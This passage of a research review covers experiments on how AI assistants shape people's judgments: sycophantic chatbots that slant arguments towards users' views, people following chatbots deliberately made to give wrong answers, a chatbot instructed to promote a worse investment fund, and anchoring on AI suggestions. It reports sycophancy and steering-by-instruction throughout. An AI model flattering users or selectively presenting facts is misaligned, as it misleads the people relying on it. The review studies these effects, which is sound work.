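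In the live experiment, the disapproving chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". When Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5, both approved about as often as the approving chatbot. The experiment therefore compares something close to an ordinary 2025 assistant with a critic few people would choose to consult. It had no group that talked to nobody, so it can't show whether the ordinary assistant made people behave worse. The researchers also deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, and no outsider judged who was at fault, so some participants who became more certain they were right may have been right.

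*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in politics. Across three experiments, 3,285 people discussed one of four political topics with a chatbot. Brief chats with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chats with disagreeable ones did the opposite. The sycophantic chatbots also raised people's opinions of their own intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

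The experiments also separated two parts of sycophancy and found that one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation drove enjoyment. So an assistant that stopped validating people could still push them towards extremes if it kept selecting facts to suit them.

### Thirty decisions, with and without an assistant

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the comparison that the studies of personal conflicts lacked. In March 2026, 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30. These included choosing how much to invest in a fund, how much of $3 to give a stranger and how much to pay for two bags of coffee, as well as estimating someone's tax bill. Most of the decisions involved real money.

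For each one, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The baseline chatbot's instructions imitated ChatGPT's style. The other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Each person experienced all three conditions.

The baseline chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the side the participant leaned towards. In an average conversation, 62% of the arguments it raised favoured that side.

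People who leaned in opposite directions made more similar final choices after a chat with the baseline chatbot, whereas they should have ended up further apart if this slant had misled them. Without a chat, the two groups' choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations. After a chat, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. Each group had moved roughly the same distance towards the other.

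Most specialists surveyed had expected a different result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups apart. The survey brought up sycophancy just before this question, which may have encouraged that answer.

The groups moved closer in 25 of the 30 decisions, and the narrowing was at least marginally significant in ten. Only one decision, the price of the coffee, showed a comparable sign of the groups moving apart, and with 30 decisions, one such result could easily be chance. The pattern did not differ detectably between moral and non-moral decisions, or between decisions with and without a correct answer.

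The size of the effect depends somewhat on how one treats three yes-or-no decisions. When people have only two options, anything that makes their choices more random brings the groups closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann repeated the analysis using participants' certainty about those three choices, and the groups then moved 0.13 standard deviations closer.

Randomness can't fully explain these results, because the chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on decisions with a correct answer. Groups converged more when the chatbot gave more objective facts, but not when conversations were longer, which suggests that the content mattered more than the extra time to think.

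The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of this benefit. It was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the participant's leaning, and 77% of its arguments did so. The groups ended about as far apart as they would have been with no chat, so greater sycophancy did harm compared with the baseline chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether their baseline chatbot was unusually mild by sending the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 73% were less slanted than the baseline chatbot, and all were less slanted than the more sycophantic one. The slant showed no trend since 2024, although developers' own tests suggest that sycophancy has fallen. Those tests mostly measure flattery and unwarranted agreement, and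 a model could improve on both while still giving more arguments for the user's leaning. The comparison covers only first replies, so it doesn't show how models behave when a user argues back.

### Allowing for an assistant's slant

People often correct for bias in advice. When a salesman praises a coat, for example, shoppers allow for his interest in selling it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users do the same with AI assistants, so only bias they don't expect misleads them.

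In their model, the assistant has its own estimate of the best answer and shifts it towards the user's leaning by an amount β. The user expects a shift of β̄, subtracts it, and gives the corrected advice a weight w. If two users' initial views differ by Δμ, the gap between them changes by:

$$\Delta\text{gap} = w\left[2(\beta - \bar{\beta}) - \Delta\mu\right]$$

Suppose two sellers of similar lamps would charge £80 and £160 without advice, a gap of £80. The assistant's own estimate is £120, and each seller gives the corrected advice a weight of 0.5.

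| Actual slant | Slant the sellers expect | Advice to each seller | Final prices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £10 | £110 and £130 | £100 and £140 | £40 |
| £10 | none | £110 and £130 | £95 and £145 | £50 |
| £30 | £10 | £90 and £150 | £90 and £150 | £60 |
| £60 | £10 | £60 and £180 | £75 and £165 | £90 |

When the sellers expect the slant, they work out the assistant's real estimate and the slant does no harm. A slant they don't expect leaves them further apart than the real estimate would. But they end up further apart than they began only if the slant is more than half the original distance between them, which here is £40.

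The second row of the table shows that sellers who expect no slant still move closer together, because even slanted advice lies between their two prices. Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence that people discount flattery. Better evidence is that participants who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those who used them less, as they would if experience had taught them what to expect. However, frequent users may also differ in other ways, such as asking better questions, and Conlon and Schwardmann describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

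In the model, unpredictable slant also makes advice less useful. In the earlier example, the lamp maker's guesses typically missed by £20 and the assistant's by £10, so the best weight for the assistant was 0.8. If the assistant's slant also varies by about £10 from one conversation to the next, its advice becomes less reliable and the best weight falls to 0.67. The lamp maker would then be right to rely on the assistant less, so she would learn less from it.

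Discounting advice works only if the advice still contains information. A seller who hears £110 can add back £10, because the number depends partly on what the assistant knows. The lamp maker who saw three brass lamps can't make a similar correction, because the assistant would have shown them to her whether or not brass sells. If she knew this, she would avoid false confidence but still not learn that steel sells.

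Users may also find it harder to correct for an assistant's agreeableness in a long conversation than in a short one. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* summarises a model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion. The user proposes a hunch, the assistant affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the assistant affirms again. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had about three minutes and only one question to settle, so they had little opportunity to enter such a spiral.

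### How far the studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result compares an ordinary assistant with no assistant. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared their two chatbots with each other, the more agreeable one left people closer to their initial leanings, as one would expect from the experiments on personal conflicts and politics.

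It is therefore still unclear whether an ordinary assistant does more harm than having no assistant, but the evidence is fairly reassuring. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, while some chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree did. The charity experiment by Maier and colleagues also found no clear effect of an ordinary assistant.

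Confidence rose in both Batista and Griffiths' number task and the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied. In those decisions that had a correct answer, people also became more accurate. In the number task, people with the ordinary chatbot grew more confident while almost all of them remained wrong, so users can't tell from their confidence whether they have become more accurate.

The information available to the assistant probably matters too. It can offer real information about a tax bill or an investment, whichever way the user is leaning. In a quarrel, it usually has only the user's side of the story, so it has less independent information to counteract the slant. The moral decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's set don't settle this point, because they mostly involved small sums and strangers, and the chatbot had all the relevant facts. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may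 have stronger effects where a person's identity is at stake.

The outcomes differ in a similar way. Dividing $3 with a stranger reveals little about someone's character, whereas admitting fault to a friend can be painful. People may be less inclined to discount a reply that makes an apology seem unnecessary, because it gives them relief as well as information.

Convergence is not always an improvement. On questions with a correct answer, the gain in accuracy suggests that people moved closer because they had learned something. Matters of taste or values have no correct answer to check against, so two groups that move towards each other after talking to the same chatbot may have become better informed, or may only have heard the same arguments.

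### Whether users want more agreement

Several experiments suggest that people prefer assistants that agree with them. This preference would give companies a reason to supply such assistants, both because of the training methods described earlier and to keep customers. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated approving replies 9 to 15% better than disapproving ones. They also said they were more likely to return to the approving adviser, by 13% in both the live chats and one of the imagined disputes. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them.

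But few people enjoy a chatbot instructed to oppose them, so these results may show a dislike of opposition more than a taste for flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral assistant. They had 500 people try it alongside a sycophantic and a challenging one, then choose which to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

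A small majority wanted agreement. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say its advice was the most objective, which suggests that users want different things from advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that people did not want more agreement than an ordinary assistant already offers. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later decision, although this difference was only marginally significant. These effects are tiny, and the underlying model mattered more. People were over 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

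Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help to reconcile these findings. They gave GPT-5.4-mini instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also used it with no such instructions. The objective version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. On a test in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, the versions differed enormously:

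| Version | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, including one about a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the version with no special instructions.

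On this evidence, users penalise an assistant that agrees less than they are used to, but don't reward one that agrees more. That would explain why users clearly favoured approving chatbots over disapproving ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann found no preference for extra agreement. It would also mean that companies have little to gain by making assistants more sycophantic, but something to lose by making them much less so.

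Users may have penalised the assistant more for its tone than for disagreeing. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both its tone and its willingness to agree, so it is unclear which change users disliked. If tone was the cause, developers could regain users' approval without losing accuracy by improving how the assistant disagrees. Participants also never saw the test of wrong answers, so they did not knowingly prefer an inaccurate assistant.

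In a second experiment, 198 people used the same versions for feedback on two emails they had drafted. People with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups. However, LLM grades of the final emails showed no clear difference in quality. The emails were simple complaints about the wrong headphones and noisy neighbours, which may have left little for stricter feedback to improve.

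A trial registered as *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (2026) should help to separate agreement from accuracy. Its participants rate answers with up to five stars, and the answers vary in whether they are correct and whether they agree with the participant. However, these ratings capture only a first impression. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were choosing a chatbot for one more decision within the same hour, and Cheng and colleagues recorded what people said they would do. None of these studies measures whether agreement keeps people using or paying for an assistant over months, which is the question that matters most to the companies that sell assistants.

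## Following the assistant when it is wrong

An assistant can also mislead someone who has no existing view for it to agree with. Suppose the lamp maker asks whether she must charge sales tax on an order from abroad, gets a wrong answer and acts on it. To measure how often people act on wrong answers, researchers need questions with known answers and control over whether the assistant gets them right.

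### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, covering 9,593 attempts at reasoning puzzles. Each person tried seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a lamp and a bulb cost £110 together, and the lamp costs £100 more than the bulb. The bulb costs £5, but the price that first comes to mind is £10, which would make the lamp £110 and the total £120.

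On each puzzle, participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It added a short explanation either way.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
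| Chatbot available, giving the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, giving the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People solving puzzles consulted a chatbot on just over half of them. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Right answers raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by about 15. Across all three experiments, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they received. They rejected another 19.7% and solved the puzzle, and rejected the remaining 7.1% but still got the puzzle wrong.

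The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of those where it was wrong. If the chatbot had no effect on people who didn't consult it, each consultation lowered the chance of a right answer by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). So in roughly a third of the cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would otherwise have answered correctly.

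Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not noticeably less confident. In the third experiment, which recorded confidence for each puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, which is close to what this report calls deference. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work, as with a calculator, but still judges the result. However, the experiments recorded people's answers but not how they reached them, so a participant who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would also have counted as surrendering.

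### Who resisted, and when

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer, rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle, by about 4.4. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were more likely to reject wrong answers. These are correlations, and people with high test scores may have rejected the wrong answers simply because they could solve the puzzles.

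In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. When people worked without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). When the chatbot was right, its regular users still solved 71.3% of puzzles under the limit, well above the 46.9% that people managed alone with no limit. A reliable assistant may therefore be most useful when people have the least time to check its answers.

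In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among the other participants. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effects of pay and feedback. Even with both, participants solved 45.5% of puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

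### How often an assistant has to be right

The first experiment's figures give a rough break-even point. If the assistant is right in a share p of cases, access to it changes average accuracy, in percentage points, by:

$$25p - 15(1-p) = 40p - 15$$

An assistant would raise accuracy if it were right more than 37.5% of the time (15/40). One that is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by 21 points.

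The break-even point is lower than the 45.8% that people scored alone. If they had copied every answer, an assistant less accurate than they were would have lowered their scores. They did better than that because they rejected more wrong answers than right ones, and perhaps because they consulted the assistant on puzzles they would have failed.

People who do well on their own need a more accurate assistant to benefit from using one. In the third experiment, participants given pay and feedback gained 16.8 points when the chatbot was right and lost 18.7 when it was wrong, so it had to be right more than 53% of the time to help them. For the other participants, the threshold was 31%. The group with pay and feedback caught more of the chatbot's errors, but they also answered more questions correctly on their own, so they had more right answers to lose by following it.

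The calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly. If the lamp maker asks whether her wiring is safe, a false alarm costs her an afternoon and a false reassurance could start a fire. The break-even point rises quickly when the mistakes an assistant introduces cost more than the ones it prevents:

| Cost of a mistake introduced, relative to one prevented | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| Equal | 37.5% |
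| 5 times | 75% |
| 20 times | 92% |

An assistant's average accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of question it gets wrong. An assistant that is right about 95% of tax questions could still be wrong about most questions on one country's new rules, so sellers who export there would be worse off for asking it about them.

Misplaced confidence does further harm, because someone who knows she is unsure can ask an accountant or postpone the decision. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

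In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a later one, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. When participants gained or lost $0.10 per answer, they consulted the model slightly less often but declined to answer only 2% of the time, compared with 21% without AI. Newer models answered many of the questions correctly, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often people meet such errors. They isolate the effect of an assistant answering a question that people would otherwise have left unanswered.

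### A failure or a sensible habit

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not inherently irrational. Suppose a participant believes that the assistant solves 95% of such puzzles and that she solves half, and that their errors are independent. If their answers differ, then by her estimates the assistant is 19 times as likely to be right as she is. She has good reason to follow it, and she has no way of knowing that the experimenters have made it wrong half the time.

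This defence depends on people noticing when an assistant is less reliable than they assumed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor before giving a final answer. Some assistants had a record of always arguing for the right answer, and others had a record of always arguing for the wrong one.

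When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they apparently could not tell from the conversation which assistant to trust. The one that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

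Feedback had a weaker effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where people still followed 58% of wrong answers. Their chatbot was right about half the time, so participants who ignored it completely would have missed good advice. An assistant that is usually right is even harder to judge, because its errors are rare and a user may learn of them late. The lamp maker might learn of her sales tax mistake only when the tax office writes to her.

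Habits formed with human experts may not transfer well to AI assistants. In a Wharton Executive Education article (2026), Shaw points out that an expert knows one field and isn't always available. The article adds that human advisers show uncertainty and sometimes admit they don't know, which prompts the listener to think. An assistant may answer just as fluently when it is wrong.

Following a usually reliable assistant is therefore sensible when errors do little harm or soon come to light. The stronger evidence of a failure is that people became more confident even when the answers were wrong, which gave them less reason to check.

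### A choice between two funds

Wrong advice can also serve somebody's interests. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index and differed only in their fees. Participants first decided how much to invest in each of six periods. Fund A then charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%. If someone invests x units per period, with a purchase fee of β and a final fee of α, the fund pays out:

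$$(x - \beta)(1 - \alpha) \times \text{growth of the index}$$

Both funds grow at the same rate, so the market doesn't affect which one is better. Before growth, someone who invests 50 units per period keeps 43.68 in fund A and 42.68 in fund B. Someone who invests 100 keeps 89.18 in A and 91.18 in B. The better choice switches from A to B at about 67 units per period.

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. Others had to exchange messages with an adviser, either a person or a chatbot running GPT-5 mini. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser a fund to promote, and human advisers earned £2.50 if the participant chose it.

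| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points or cut it by 29.3, depending on which fund it promoted. By the same break-even calculation, it would have to promote the better fund 55% of the time for its gains to offset its harm. That is higher than for the puzzles, partly because more people chose well without help. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini neutrally, it picked the better fund in 99% of 1,000 tests. The experiment therefore measures how far a chatbot can steer people when instructed to, which matters if the company that supplies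 it also sells the product.

Both chatbots moved investors further than the lay advisers did. Their advantage over professional financial advisers is less certain, because only 200 investors received professional advice. When the adviser promoted the worse fund, chance could explain the difference between the chatbots and the professionals.

Participants using the bank's chatbot knew that a bank representative would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but this made no detectable difference, possibly because they didn't know which fund earned the bonus. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model of slanted advice, a person can correct for a bias only if she knows its direction. But clearer disclosure may not be enough. Greubel and colleagues cite a study by Salvi and colleagues in which explicitly labelling sponsored products did not significantly reduce a persuasive chatbot's effect.

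The chatbot's bad advice misled many people on a choice that most got right without it. Among those who had invested enough for fund B to be better, 87.7% chose it on their own, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted fund A. Many may have relied on a rule of thumb, such as choosing the lower percentage fee, and a confident argument could easily override that. The sums were also small. For someone investing 100 units, the worse fund paid only about 2% less, so participants had little reason to check the arithmetic.

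### Deference in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harmful deference in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, or that her value judgements or actions don't fit her own values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. The rates for severe cases come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

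| Type of potential harm | What happens in the conversation | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on the assistant to decide what is right or wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over personal decisions, or asks for messages to send word for word | 1 in 6,000 |

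Mild cases of each type were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

Users usually invited this influence by asking what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and they seldom objected to the reply. Reality distortion most often came through sycophantic validation. The potential for distortion usually grew over these conversations, much like the spiral in which a user returns with ever bolder hunches.

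In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it. In 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600, they appeared to have taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then returned to say they regretted it.

Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because many people who regret following advice never tell the assistant. But other errors may have inflated the rates. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the conversations, and in a test more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The scale has only four levels, so the model could rate a moderate case as severe and still be within one level. For something as rare as 1 in 1,300, even a few such mistakes could change the estimate a lot. A transcript also gives only one side of a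 quarrel, and it can't show what the user would have believed or done without Claude.

Users' ratings are an unreliable sign of harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably.

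### Acting on personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK for a trial that followed them after their conversation with an AI ended. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, led the study. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

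Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies with a chatbot that had no instructions to advise them. The high figure for the control group suggests that some people readily say they followed advice, or that much of the advice was easy to follow. Nobody checked what participants had done.

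Giving the model personal details about users raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as likely to report following advice with serious consequences as advice with minor ones, and 62% did so even for the problems they considered most severe. This could mean that people don't become more careful when more is at stake. It could also mean that the advice was good, since reviewers found potentially harmful content in only 0.09% of the model's messages, and a filter removed it before participants saw it.

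The advice brought no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. Well-being was slightly lower in the advice group immediately after the conversation, but the groups no longer differed by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who hadn't, but the same was true of people who had followed advice about their hobbies. People who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

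## The first suggestion as a starting point

An assistant can influence someone who never copies its answer, because its first suggestion can act as an anchor.

### The wheel of fortune

In their best-known anchoring experiment, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People watched it spin, said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then estimated the actual percentage. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, while people who saw 65 estimated 45% (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*).

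Participants had every reason to think the number was random, so they should have ignored it. Instead, a 55-point difference on the wheel produced a 20-point difference in their estimates. Dividing 20 by 55 gives an anchoring index of 0.36, where 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the number did. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) reports that human experiments typically find an index of about 0.4 to 0.6.

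Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring. One is that people start from the number and adjust only until they reach an answer that seems plausible, so they stop too early. The other is selective recall. Wondering whether the answer could be 65% brings to mind facts that fit a high figure, and those facts then shape the estimate. An assistant may strengthen the second process because it usually gives reasons for its number. If it justifies £140 by mentioning the hand-finished brass, the lamp maker has a reason for a high price in mind before she has thought of any for a low one.

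Starting from a given figure is often sensible. Collins gives the example of a buyer who values a four-bedroom house by starting from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door.

### Why moving towards advice does not prove anchoring

An assistant's £140 differs from a number on a wheel because it contains information. In the earlier example, the lamp maker's errors were typically £20 and the assistant's, independent of hers, were £10, so the best weight on its estimate was 0.8. At any weight w, the standard deviation, or typical size, of her final error is:

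$$\sqrt{(1-w)^2 \times 20^2 + w^2 \times 10^2}$$

| Weight on the assistant's estimate | Standard deviation of the final error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | £20.00 |
| 0.25 | £15.21 |
| 0.5 (moves halfway) | £11.18 |
| 0.8 | £8.94 |
| 1 (copies it) | £10.00 |

A seller who moves four-fifths of the way from their own price to the assistant's is therefore making the best possible use of the suggestion. One who gives their own price more weight and moves only halfway would have done better to copy the assistant's price.

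Some researchers nevertheless treat movement towards advice as a measure of anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists using an AI system, reports an average weight on advice of 0.51 and calls this a moderate degree of anchoring. But the ideal weight is 0.5 if the pathologists and the system are equally accurate and make independent errors, and it is higher the more accurate the system is relative to the pathologists. The pathologists also moved further towards the advice under time pressure, which could be sensible too, since rushed people have more reason to doubt their own judgement.

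Collins raises a similar objection to a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people predicted whether students would pass a class. Participants saw facts about each student and a prediction from a simple AI model. Rastogi and colleagues told them the model was 85% accurate and chose training examples to match. In the first experiment, the researchers reversed 8 of the model's 36 predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58%. People with 25 seconds per student rejected more of the reversed predictions than people with less time, and the researchers concluded that the extra time helped them adjust away from an anchor.

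Collins replies that people who believe a model is 85% accurate have good reason to follow it. In the second experiment, people with the model did worse than people without it when it was wrong and better when it was right. To avoid the losses and keep the gains, they would have had to know which predictions were wrong. The groups had similar overall accuracy, as one would expect when the model is about as good as the people using it.

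Collins also argues that people more often give good advice too little weight. He cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That shows people combine their judgement with AI poorly, but following bad advice could cause this as well as ignoring good advice. His stronger point is that the student experiments can be explained without anchoring, though they don't rule it out.

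Two kinds of experiment can separate anchoring from sensible use of advice. In one, the number carries no information, as with the wheel, so any influence it has on people's estimates is a mistake. In the other, everyone gets the same advice, but some people see it before forming their own estimate and others after. The best weight to give the advice doesn't depend on this order, so someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would reach the same answer either way.

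### Advice before or after one's own answer

The newest of these experiments, reported in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), looked at lasting effects. In it, 552 US adults checked claims with AI, and some saw its verdict first while others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, Trattner detected no advantage for the people who had started with the evidence. The result is weak evidence about anchoring at the moment of decision. The order of presentation was also not the only difference, because an evidence-first tool can require more effort and encourage people to read the sources.

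*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a more direct test, although without an assistant. Participants saw a high or low number either before or after some background information, then gave an estimate. Their estimates moved 51% of the way from the number to the true answer when the number came first, and 68% when it came last. For example, if the true answer were 100 and the number 200, the estimates would be 149 and 132. If people gave most weight to whatever they had read last, the number would have had more influence when it came last. People who see a number first may interpret everything they read afterwards based on it.

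Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge defendants' guilt from witness testimony. An invented AI system rated two cases correctly and the third wrongly. Half the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the system's rating, and the other half saw the rating first. Everyone also had to confirm or change the system's rating. The table shows how many were right in the third case.

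| Judgement | Judged before seeing the AI's rating | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The large gap in the top row is between people who had not yet seen the wrong rating and people who had. It shows that the rating influenced them, but sensible use of advice would also produce a gap. The bottom row is the better test of whether the order mattered, because by then both groups had seen the same rating. Chance could explain the remaining difference. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. When confirming or changing the rating, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

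Few participants fully adopted the system's wrong rating. In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 did, while 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, which also counted as an error. One would expect this kind of compromise from people weighing clear testimony against a system that had just been right twice.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a clearer effect of order among experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI tool's results immediately, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. The tool showed a confidence percentage for each finding and put a red flag on those at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the results immediately reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. With so few participants, this difference is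 only weak evidence that order matters.

The flags allow a more precise test because a finding with 58% confidence is almost as likely to be real as one with 61%, but only the second has a flag.

| AI's confidence | Reported when AI results came first | Reported when AI results came second |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

Reports rose by 28 percentage points across the flagging threshold when radiologists saw the flags from the start, but by 15 points when they made a diagnosis before seeing them. The flag gave little information beyond the percentage shown beside it, so much of the 13-point difference looks like anchoring. However, a radiologist could reasonably have taken the flag as the developers' view of when to act, which would be additional information.

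This anchoring did not measurably reduce accuracy. The two groups scored 91% and 90%, and the tool alone scored 94%. Those who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the tool, even though the tool was usually right. Their own first answers had apparently become anchors. Asking people to answer first is a common proposal for reducing anchoring, but it may replace the tool's suggestion with their own first answer as the anchor.

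People in all these experiments saw a fixed number or verdict, so the results may not apply to conversations in which an assistant argues for its answer. In *Anchor-In-The-Loop*, Suffel (2026) has designed a forecasting experiment that varies both the order of the advice and the warnings about its accuracy, but has not yet reported results.

### Four experts and a list of topics

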